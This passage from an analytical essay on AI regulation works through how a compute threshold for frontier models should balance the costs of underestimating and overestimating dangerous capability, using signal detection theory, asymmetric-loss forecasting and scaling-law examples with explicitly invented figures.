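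The harm a missed capability would do is much less certain. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from text. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how much these material barriers hold people back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), warns of severe and potentially irreversible harms but acknowledges that experts disagree about their probability. A real developer would have trouble defending any particular figure for the harm, such as the $500 million in the example above.

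### What an overestimate costs

There are some published figures for paperwork. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies developing the most powerful models should report to it every quarter. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), they would have to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. A company that no longer met the conditions would still have to file seven more quarterly reports saying that nothing had changed. (President Trump rescinded the order behind the proposal in January 2025.)

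The bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this would be about 333 hours per company if there were 15. Three industry groups told the bureau that the total was much too low. One technology executive estimated that the survey would cost each company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours for the first year, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140.

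All of these numbers are uncertain. Rinehart calls official estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable" and cites a government review of 200 of them, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Even so, quarterly reporting is a small expense for a company that can afford a 10^26 FLOP run, since the executive's upper figure is about 1.2% of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for the hardware in such a run.

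The burden of compliance may matter more to smaller organizations. Much of the work is the same whatever the company's size, so a rule that covers many harmless models favors large companies and may concentrate the industry. As hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, more developers with modest resources will cross any fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler expect the requirements to become more burdensome for these developers and oversight to become more costly for the regulator. ITIF, a technology think tank, adds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting could weigh disproportionately on open-source projects, which do not fit traditional ideas of ownership. It can be unclear who should report a model that volunteers built together.

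Restrictions on release do more harm, because people lose the benefits of a harmless model or get them late. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. After courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan don't estimate the dollar value of the benefits that a similar restriction on AI would delay, and Rinehart describes the wider economic impact of AI regulation as "largely unexplored".

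A regulator also has limited staff, so the time an expert spends on a large but harmless model is taken from other problems. Raman and colleagues worry that attention to advanced, sometimes futuristic capabilities can sideline the hazards of present models. False alarms also reduce a regulator's credibility. If an agency declares nine models dangerous and all turn out to be harmless, companies and legislators will be slower to act on the tenth announcement, even if it is correct. No one knows how large this effect is for AI.

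An exaggerated forecast may speed up the development it warns about. A government that believes a rival's next model will be militarily decisive has a reason to hurry its own. The US reporting proposal included a similar motive. According to the Federal Register, the government wanted the information partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models, so that the defense industry could keep up with other countries.

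### One extrapolation, two inferences

A scaling extrapolation can support both the inference that larger models may be dangerous, which triggers scrutiny, and the inference that smaller models are not dangerous, which exempts them. A rule with a compute threshold relies on both. Someone who takes scaling seriously therefore won't necessarily favor caution, though people often assume they will.

If underestimating capability is worse than overestimating it, a regulator needs less evidence to examine a model and more evidence to exempt one. Suppose the regulator thinks a model is worth examining if it has at least a 5% chance of having dangerous capability X. A forecaster who trusts the scaling relation gives a large model a 30% chance and a small one a 3% chance. The regulator examines the large model, although it probably lacks X, and exempts the small one.

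Suppose a skeptic then persuades the forecaster that compute is a poorer guide to capability than the forecaster had thought. The forecaster moves the two probabilities closer together, to 20% for the large model and 10% for the small one. The regulator still examines the large model but can no longer exempt the small one. For this regulator, doubt about scaling leads to more scrutiny and is the more cautious position. The weakness of compute as a predictor can therefore justify more attention to small models as well as less attention to large ones.

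There are good reasons to doubt that low training compute justifies exempting a model. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could present significant risks, and ITIF objected that the US proposal could overlook capable models for this reason. Raman and colleagues note that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs. McCandlish's remark about Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP shows that the problem arises in practice.

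Examining every small model would be expensive, however, because there are so many. If each examination costs $100,000, ten large models cost $1 million to examine and a thousand small ones cost $100 million. A regulator could instead use a second test to catch the exceptions. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations or the number of users, and they think most requirements on AI should not depend on training compute. A model below the threshold would then be exempt from one set of duties but still subject to the others.

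### Why the severity of the duty matters

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. If a compute threshold only requires registration, an overestimate of capability at worst makes some companies do more paperwork than the regulator intended. Casper and colleagues call this burden practically negligible compared with the risks of AI, though they quantify neither.

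Another invented example shows how much the duty can matter. Suppose a model with capability X would do $1 billion of harm if nobody intervened. A report to the government would cost $100,000 and help officials prevent 5% of the harm. A ban on release would prevent 90% but also deprive the developer and its customers of $600 million in benefits.

| Duty | Harm prevented if the model has X | Cost of the duty | Extra cost of an underestimate | Extra cost of an overestimate | Cost ratio |
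|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $50 million | $0.1 million | $49.9 million | $0.1 million | 499 |
| Ban | $900 million | $600 million | $300 million | $600 million | 0.5 |

The forecast and the model are the same in both rows, but the regulator should worry almost entirely about underestimates under a reporting duty and more about overestimates under a ban. The reporting duty has a far higher ratio, even though it prevents much less harm, because it costs so little to impose on a harmless model. "Better safe than sorry" is therefore a much stronger argument for a reporting duty than for a ban.

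The ratio for a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that developers can remove them if they prove unnecessary. If tests could clear a harmless model after three months, an overestimate would cost $50 million in delayed benefits instead of $600 million, and the ratio for the ban would rise from 0.5 to 6. This assumes that the tests are reliable and that the regulator lifts the ban.

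Some process rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues' own list of 15 regulatory goals includes independent risk assessments, which take much more work than registering a model. In response to the complaint about burdens, they say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to even the most demanding practices. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but it does little to address the burden on a smaller company that crosses the threshold and has made no such commitment.

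They also consider the objection that reporting could gradually lead to heavier regulation. They think this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democratic society should not need protection from such information. A developer may still reasonably count the chance of later restrictions among the drawbacks of a reporting duty.

### The dispute over which mistake is worse

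Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because evidence about AI arrives more slowly than the technology changes. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma as they describe it doesn't establish which mistake is worse.

Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers neglect effects that are unprecedented or hard to measure. Demanding more proof therefore favors inaction, and they note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made such demands to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that AI is comparably dangerous, since a company with a harmless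 product would also ask for evidence before accepting restrictions.

The California report moves partway toward them. Governor Newsom requested it in the same month that he vetoed an AI safety bill and called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and colleagues concluded that evidence should include predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. By that standard, a regulator may use a good capability forecast as evidence.

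Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain to the public any forecast it acts on. This matters most when a policy has serious drawbacks that affect some people more than others, as restricting open models would. In a footnote, they conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", meaning that advocates of restriction must justify their probability estimates and address the suspicion that these are too high.

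Their main target is the forecast that AI will cause human extinction. There are no similar past events and no reliable theory from which to calculate its probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual ways of scoring forecasters encourage high estimates of rare events. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores only about 0.01 worse. If it does, the second scores about 9.2 worse, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. A forecaster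 with a wide range of uncertainty can therefore reduce the risk of a large penalty by reporting the upper end of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster who was otherwise right but never went below 1%.

These criticisms apply much less to the early steps of a compute-based forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because forecasters can build a track record on them, and they think such forecasts can inform lower-stakes policies. They also caution that a benchmark score reveals little about real-world effects. A forecaster who predicts the score of a 10^26 FLOP model can expect a clear answer within months. Even if the scaling law is accurate, the claim that a model with that score will lead to a catastrophe needs a separate justification.

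One reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a good policy should also work reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high. Despite this objection, Narayanan and Kapoor's asymmetry still holds as a principle about who has to justify the use of state power, but it does not show that overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

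In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI develops as an ordinary technology. Their 2026 essay leaves more room for precaution. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to anticipated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider a rumored plan for voluntary tests before release fairly mild, and mainly criticize licensing and limits on open models.

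The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency and auditing requirements, which are close to what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. Casper and Kapoor were both in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Few of these authors would object strongly to a threshold that triggered only a report.

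They differ more over restrictions, where the size of the harm matters a great deal. If the harm in the earlier example were $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the cost ratio for a ban would rise from 0.5 to 14. People who expect a catastrophe and people who expect manageable damage can therefore agree on the forecast and the method of calculation but disagree about which mistake is worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather reduce the harm itself, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. Such measures make an underestimate less harmful without making an overestimate more harmful, and they work regardless of how much compute went into a model. A defense that relies on restricting AI could fail suddenly if a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US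 government has done little of this work so far. Until it does more, an underestimate will do as much harm as before, and regulators should consider the defenses that exist now when deciding what evidence to require for an exemption.

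## Calculating a cutoff and a safety margin from error costs

Suppose a regulator thinks a model has probability p of having dangerous capability X. Examining a harmless model costs one unit more than leaving it alone, and exempting a dangerous model costs R units more than examining it, so R is the cost ratio. The expected extra cost is then 1 − p for examining the model and p × R for exempting it. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + R), so the regulator should examine the model if p is higher than that. The cutoff is 50% when R is 1, 10% when R is 9, and 1% when R is 99.

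The developer in the earlier example had a ratio of 24, so it should pay for strong security if there is more than a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. The ban on release had a ratio of 0.5, so it makes sense only if that chance is above 67%. A regulator who examines every model with at least a 5% chance of having X is acting as if an underestimate were 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

This calculation assumes that the regulator already has a probability, but the evidence is usually a score, such as a model's result on a biology test or the loss that a scaling law predicts for it. Someone has to choose the score at which precautions begin.

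### Two groups with overlapping scores

In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) take Rudner's conclusion as given and ask where to set the standard of evidence. Philosophers who accept the argument from inductive risk have mostly discussed this question informally, without a model for calculating a number. Kaivanto and Steel borrow a model from signal detection theory, which scientists have used since the Second World War to choose cutoffs in fields such as medicine, meteorology and fraud detection.

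Their main example is a medical test that gives each patient a score. Ill patients tend to score higher than healthy ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any cutoff will miss some ill patients or alarm some healthy ones. Each of the four possible results has a cost:

| | Score above the cutoff | Score below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | C_TP (true positive) | C_FN (false negative) |
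| Patient is healthy | C_FP (false positive) | C_TN (true negative) |

For AI models, "ill" becomes "dangerous", a false positive is an overestimate, and a false negative is an underestimate. The remaining input is the base rate p, the share of patients who are ill. The expected cost per patient is

p × [(1 − miss rate) × C_TP + miss rate × C_FN] + (1 − p) × [false-alarm rate × C_FP + (1 − false-alarm rate) × C_TN]

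plus the price of the test itself, which is the same for every cutoff. Lowering the cutoff slightly catches a few more ill patients and alarms a few more healthy ones. It is worth doing until the harm from the extra false alarms equals the benefit from the extra cases caught. At the best cutoff, k, this gives

f_ill(k) / f_healthy(k) = [(1 − p) / p] × [(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP)]

Here f_ill(k) and f_healthy(k) are the heights of the two distributions at the cutoff, so the left side measures how much more common that score is among ill patients than among healthy ones. On the right, the first bracket is the odds that a patient is healthy before anyone runs the test. The second is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the extra cost of a miss, which is 1/R. (Kaivanto and Steel write the left side as the slope of a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate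 for every possible cutoff. It is the same quantity.)

If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the healthy group's mean is 0, the cutoff has a simple formula:

k = (1/m) × [ln(C_FP − C_TN) − ln(C_FN − C_TP) + ln(1 − p) − ln(p) + m²/2]

The only new symbol is m, the ill group's mean, which shows how well the test separates the groups. In terms of the cost ratio, the formula becomes

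k = m/2 + (1/m) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × R)]

With equal costs and equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the two means. A higher cost ratio lowers the cutoff, and a lower base rate raises it. The chance that a patient who scores exactly k is ill is always 1/(1 + R), as in the simple calculation for the regulator. The costs therefore determine how probable the illness must be before the doctor acts, and the base rate and the test determine which score corresponds to that probability.

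The differences in the formula also include the benefits of being right. If no treatment exists, C_TP is almost as high as C_FN, so missing a case makes little difference, however severe the disease is. Kaivanto and Steel disagree with philosophers who have argued that only the harms of error should affect the standard. They point out that the cost of a missed opportunity depends on the benefit it would have brought.

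### Why high stakes may not justify a low cutoff

Kaivanto and Steel apply the model to tuberculosis, using an estimate from 1971 that missing a case is 400 times as costly as a false alarm. With so high a ratio, one might expect the best cutoff to be very low everywhere. They keep the ratio fixed, assume a fairly weak test (m = 1), and vary only the base rate:

| Population | Cases per 100,000 people | Best false-positive rate | Share of cases caught |
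|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1.6% | 14% |
| Romania | 118 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka, Zambia | 870 | 78% | 96% |

The formula gives 1.7% for the United States, a difference too small to matter. Compared with the United States, Lusaka has about 17 times the rate of disease and 49 times the best false-positive rate. In the United States, the best cutoff misses 86% of cases, even though each miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. This is because there are nearly 2,000 healthy people for every ill one, and a weak test with a low cutoff would give a false alarm to many of them.

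The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose that safe models have a mean score of 0 on a test of dangerous capability, dangerous models have a mean score of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, as are the base rates and cost ratios in the table.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
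| 10% | 1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.95 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

At a base rate of 10%, raising the ratio from 1 to 10 lowers the cutoff from 2.10 to 0.95. The regulator should now act at any probability of danger above 9%. An untested model already has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should act unless the score lowers that chance below 9%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same ratio gives a cutoff of 3.30, because the score has to raise the probability from 0.1% to 9% before acting is worthwhile.

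Suppose a regulator ignored the base rate and kept the cutoff at 0.95. Among 100,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, the regulator would miss about 15 dangerous models and flag about 17,000 safe ones. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as ten, the total loss is about 17,300 units. With a cutoff of 3.30, the regulator would miss 90 dangerous models and flag 48 safe ones, for a total loss of about 950 units. Flagging nothing would result in a loss of only 1,000 units, so the test is barely worth running even at the best cutoff.

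High stakes therefore justify a low cutoff only if they are high enough to make up for the low base rate. Here the cost ratio would have to be about 1,100 to bring the cutoff back down to 0.95, and a ratio that large is more plausible for a light duty than for a severe one. With the earlier invented ratios of 499 for a reporting duty and 0.5 for a ban, the cutoffs at a base rate of 0.1% are 1.35 and 4.80. A developer whose model scores 2 should then have to file a report but be free to release the model.

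A better test would reduce misses much more than a moderate increase in the stakes would. If dangerous models had a mean score of 4 instead of 2, the best cutoff at the low base rate would miss 20% of them instead of 90%, and would still flag fewer than one safe model in a thousand.

With a weak test, the best cutoff depends mostly on what the regulator believed before testing. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with lead poisoning in a population where 12% were affected. In the medical study they use, an undetected case cost $6,159 and a detected one $4,361, while a false alarm cost $168 and a correct negative $63. Missing a case therefore cost $1,798 more than detecting it, and a false alarm cost $105 more than a correct negative. The ratio is about 17, which makes treatment worthwhile at any probability above 5.5%. Since the base rate is higher than that, a test that hardly separates the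 groups should flag nearly everyone. By their formula, the best false-positive rate is about 64% for a test with m = 1 and 28% for one with m = 2. It falls to the conventional 5% only when the test is nearly perfect.

Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, so similar reasoning applies to exemptions for small models. If the chance that an untested small model is dangerous starts above 1/(1 + R), low compute justifies an exemption only if it is quite good evidence of safety. If the chance starts far below that level, even weak evidence is enough.

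### Which models belong in the group

A base rate describes a particular group, and the choice of group can change the cutoff. Kaivanto and Steel note that tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the country as a whole. A prison doctor who uses the cutoff for the general population will miss many cases that a cutoff based on the prison rate would catch. They say one can interpret this as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives, even if the doctor doesn't intend it.

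The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are large, and only ten models, all of them large, are dangerous. The base rate for the whole group is 0.1%, so at a cost ratio of 10 the regulator would choose a cutoff of 3.30 and miss nine of the ten dangerous models. Among the large models the base rate is 10%, so the regulator would choose a cutoff of 0.95, which would miss one or two dangerous models and flag about 15 safe ones. The total cost would fall from about 95 units to 30, with the same test and the same cost for each type of error.

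Sorting models by training compute can thus be useful even if compute is a poor guide to any single model, because it separates groups with different base rates. For the same reason, a developer can't refute a strict standard for large models by pointing out that nearly all AI models are harmless, since most of those are small variants that nobody proposed to examine.

Doctors can estimate the base rate of tuberculosis by counting cases, but there is no comparable count of dangerous AI models. Any figure for their base rate will mix evidence from tests with the forecaster's own judgment. The rate may also change within a year as training methods improve.

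### The quantile rule for a compute threshold

A regulator who sets a compute threshold has to choose one level of compute in advance instead of judging models one at a time. Suppose models become dangerous at some level of compute, but nobody knows exactly what it is. A threshold above that level leaves out some dangerous models, and one below it includes some safe ones.

The economist Clive Granger studied forecasting with unequal error costs in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), reprinted in Granger (2001). Forecasters usually assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square, so an error of +2 is as bad as one of −2. Granger thought this unrealistic in economics and management. For example, a shop that loses more from empty shelves than from leftover stock should order more than it expects to sell. Granger suggested that forecasters could account for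 unequal costs by adding a constant to the forecast. He described the method as useful though not optimal, and showed that under fairly general conditions the constant is zero when the costs are symmetric.

If costs grow in proportion to the size of the error, it is easy to find the best threshold. Measure compute in orders of magnitude, so that 10^26 FLOP is 26. Let each order of magnitude by which the threshold is too low cost one unit, and each by which it is too high cost R units. Write F(t) for the probability that danger begins below t. Now raise the threshold t by a tiny step:

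1. With probability F(t), danger begins below t, and the step makes an existing gap wider. This costs R per unit of the step.
2. With probability 1 − F(t), danger begins above t, and the step frees some harmless models from the rule. This saves 1 per unit of the step.
3. The regulator should keep raising the threshold until the expected cost equals the expected saving, so R × F(t) = 1 − F(t).
4. Therefore F(t) = 1/(1 + R).

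The best threshold is the 1/(1 + R) quantile of the distribution for where danger begins. When the ratio R is 9, this is the 10% quantile, the level at which there is a one in ten chance that danger has already begun. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the same rule for economic forecasts and note that it does not require a normal distribution.

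As an illustration, suppose that the forecaster's distribution for the starting point of danger is normal with a mean of 26, or 10^26 FLOP. These values are invented and are not an estimate of where danger actually begins. The table gives the best threshold in FLOP for two standard deviations, one of them a full order of magnitude and the other half of one:

| Cost ratio | Quantile | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
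|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 9 | 10% | 5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 19 | 5% | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 99 | 1% | 5 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^24 |

The safety margin is the distance between the best estimate and the threshold. It equals the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 9 that number is 1.28, so the margin is 1.28 orders of magnitude if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and 0.64 if it is half an order. The margin is zero if the regulator knows exactly where danger begins, whatever the ratio, or if the two errors are equally costly, even if the uncertainty is wide. In either case, the threshold should be at the best estimate.

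The margin grows slowly with the ratio. Raising the ratio from 9 to 99 does not quite double the margin, whereas halving the standard deviation always halves it. A developer who thinks a threshold is too low may therefore gain more by helping the regulator learn where danger begins than by arguing about the cost of paperwork.

Christoffersen and Diebold's main criticism of Granger's approach is that the right margin changes whenever the uncertainty does. Suppose a regulator with a ratio of 9 adopts a fixed margin of 1.28 orders of magnitude, and new tests then reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The fixed margin now has an expected cost of 1.28 units, because the threshold is almost certainly far too low. This is worse than having no margin, which would have an expected cost of 0.40, while the correct new margin of 0.13 would have an expected cost of 0.18.

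The quantile rule also works for errors measured on other scales. The derivation used orders of magnitude, but Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that the same quantile is best if costs are proportional to the error on any other scale that rises with the first. That scale could be the number of models. If each harmless model the threshold covers requires the same paperwork, and each dangerous model it misses does the same harm on average, both costs are proportional to the number of models between the threshold and the point where danger begins. The rule therefore holds even though there are many more small models than large ones. The cost ratio is then the extra cost of one missed model divided by the extra cost of one needless inclusion.

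### Asking forecasters for the right number

Someone who asks a forecaster for a "best estimate" of where danger begins may get either a mean or a median. Gneiting demonstrates the problem with three simulated forecasters of a volatile asset price. The statistician knows the process behind the prices and always forecasts the true mean. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96 and the statistician's was 0.97, so the pessimist won by this common measure without using any data. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist did best.

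The statistician lost because the absolute error rewards forecasters for giving the median, and nobody had said that the median was wanted. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a single number should either name the quantity they want or announce the scoring method in advance. A regulator with a cost ratio of 9 could ask for the 10% quantile and penalize a forecast that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount.

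Gneiting would prefer that forecasters report whole distributions. Each user could then read off the quantile that fits its own costs.

### When large errors cost disproportionately more

Under the linear rule, a threshold set two orders of magnitude too high does twice as much harm as one set one order too high. The true difference may be much greater. A model just past the point where models become dangerous might save a criminal some work, while one trained with a hundred times the compute might make a much worse attack possible.

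Christoffersen and Diebold also study a "linex" cost, which is close to linear on one side and exponential on the other. For a threshold that is x orders of magnitude too high, with x negative if it is too low, the cost is

b × (e^(a × x) − a × x − 1)

The constant b sets the overall scale, and a sets how fast the harm grows as the threshold rises above the starting point of danger. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best threshold is μ − (a/2) × σ². The margin now depends on the square of the standard deviation. The table compares the two rules, with a set at 2.56 so that they agree when the standard deviation is 1:

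| Standard deviation | Margin with linear costs and a ratio of 9 | Margin with linex costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.12 |

With linex costs, the cost ratio depends on the size of the error. In this example, a threshold that is one order of magnitude too high costs 5.7 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, and for errors of two orders of magnitude the ratio is 39. Large errors matter most, so the margin grows quickly as they become more likely.

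Steeper costs can raise the threshold. Suppose both costs grow with the square of the error, and an underestimate is still nine times as costly as an equally large overestimate. The best forecast is then an expectile, which balances the average sizes of the errors on each side instead of their frequencies. For the distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it gives a threshold of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^24 under linear costs. The threshold rises because squaring heavily penalizes covering harmless models far below the point where danger begins. Whether catastrophic harm requires an extra margin therefore also depends on how the cost of over-inclusion grows.

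### Working back from a threshold to a cost ratio

Solving the same formulas for the cost ratio shows that a threshold t implies a ratio of [1 − F(t)] / F(t). Under the illustrative distribution with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16% chance that danger begins below 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level implies a ratio of 0.84 to 0.16, or about 5.3. A threshold of 10^26 implies that the two errors are equally costly.

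These figures depend on the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the threshold of 10^25 would imply a cost ratio of about 43. If the mean were 25, it would imply equal costs. A regulator who fears underestimates can therefore choose the same threshold as one who expects danger to begin at lower compute, so we can't infer a regulator's reasoning from the threshold alone.

Economists have an advantage here because they can study many forecasts by the same organization. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) examined forecasts of government budget deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. In 15 or 17 out of 20 years, the deficits of Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were smaller than the IMF had forecast for the current year. If costs are linear and the IMF used its information well, it was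 acting as if underpredicting a deficit were at least three times as costly as overpredicting it. The paper's tests rejected the hypothesis of rational forecasting in 36 cases when they assumed equal costs, but in only seven when they allowed unequal but still linear costs.

An apparent bias may therefore be deliberate caution. But Elliott and colleagues warn that their samples are small, and a forecaster who is mistaken in the same direction every year can look much like a cautious one. Someone who tries to infer a cost ratio from a single compute threshold has only one choice to study and no record of outcomes to compare it with.

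Kaivanto and Steel apply the reverse calculation to the 5% significance level. In the example with means of 0 and 2, a regulator who lets 5% of safe models fail the test has the best policy at a base rate of 10% if underestimates cost about 2.5 times as much as overestimates. At a base rate of 0.1%, underestimates would have to cost 275 times as much. Some philosophers have argued that the 5% level is too strict whenever missing a hazard is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that even if missing a hazard costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the 5% level may be right or too lenient when nearly all the suspected hazards are harmless.

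Working backward from a cutoff gives the ratio of error costs that would justify it, but that ratio may have nothing to do with why anyone chose the cutoff. A regulator may have picked 10^25 FLOP because it was a round number or covered about the right number of companies. The implied ratio is still useful, because a regulator who finds it absurd has a reason to change the threshold or explain what is wrong with the assumed distribution.

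### Disputed probabilities and unbounded costs

The most obvious difficulty is that people disagree about the probabilities. Kaivanto and Steel quote a footnote from Douglas's 2009 book in which she doubts that Bayesian methods are useful when people dispute both the prior probabilities and how strongly the evidence bears on the hypothesis. She writes that even abundant evidence may never lead the two sides to agree in such cases. Base rates strongly affect the cutoff, so this disagreement is a serious problem for AI models.

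Disagreement about the base rate does not always prevent a decision. In the earlier test, with means of 0 and 2 and a cost ratio of 10, if experts' base rates range from 1% to 30%, their cutoffs range from 2.15 down to 0.27. All of them should agree to flag a model that scores 3 and to clear one that scores −1. They disagree only about models that score between 0.27 and 2.15, and a better test may be worth paying for in those cases. If the experts can't agree even on a rough range of probabilities, the regulator will need a different kind of rule, such as a precautionary one.

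If an underestimate could be infinitely costly, the cutoff probability 1/(1 + R) falls to zero and the regulator must flag everything. Very large finite costs have a similar effect. With a ratio of one million and the illustrative distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A single A100 processor running at full speed could perform that many operations in a little over nine weeks, so the rule would cover many hobbyists and students. Few people would accept this conclusion. It depends on the probability the forecaster gives to a one-in-a-million event, which nobody can check against experience.

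The distribution may also have the wrong shape. Suppose the forecaster has overlooked a 10% chance that a breakthrough in training methods will make danger begin around 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^26, with a standard deviation of 1 in either case. Including that possibility changes the thresholds as follows:

| Cost ratio | Without the breakthrough | With a 10% chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |
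| 9 | 5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 99 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^21 |

The middle of the distribution hardly changes, but the threshold falls by a factor of about six at a cost ratio of 9 and about 90 at a cost ratio of 99. The more someone fears underestimates, the more the threshold depends on the far end of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. This dependence is even stronger with linex costs. Christoffersen and Diebold's result for linex costs requires a normal distribution, and if extreme outcomes are sufficiently more likely than under a normal distribution, the expected cost is infinite for every threshold.

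Algorithmic progress also lowers the best threshold. A tenfold gain in efficiency shifts the whole distribution down by one order of magnitude, so a regulator who chose 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^23 to keep the same one-in-ten chance that danger begins below it.

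## How far and in which direction compute-based forecasts have erred

The right safety margin depends on how far forecasts tend to miss, and past misses are the best evidence of that. Developers have predicted their own next model's loss quite accurately, but predictions of what models can do have been much less accurate. Capability predictions based on training compute alone have mostly been too low.

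### Predicting loss from compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave scaling laws their modern form in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and Kaplan also wrote about loss limits in 2026.) They found that loss fell along smooth curves as models, data and compute grew, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text.

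Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the older Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. The paper's formula for predicting loss from parameters and tokens gives 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On a broad benchmark of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%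 and Gopher 60%.

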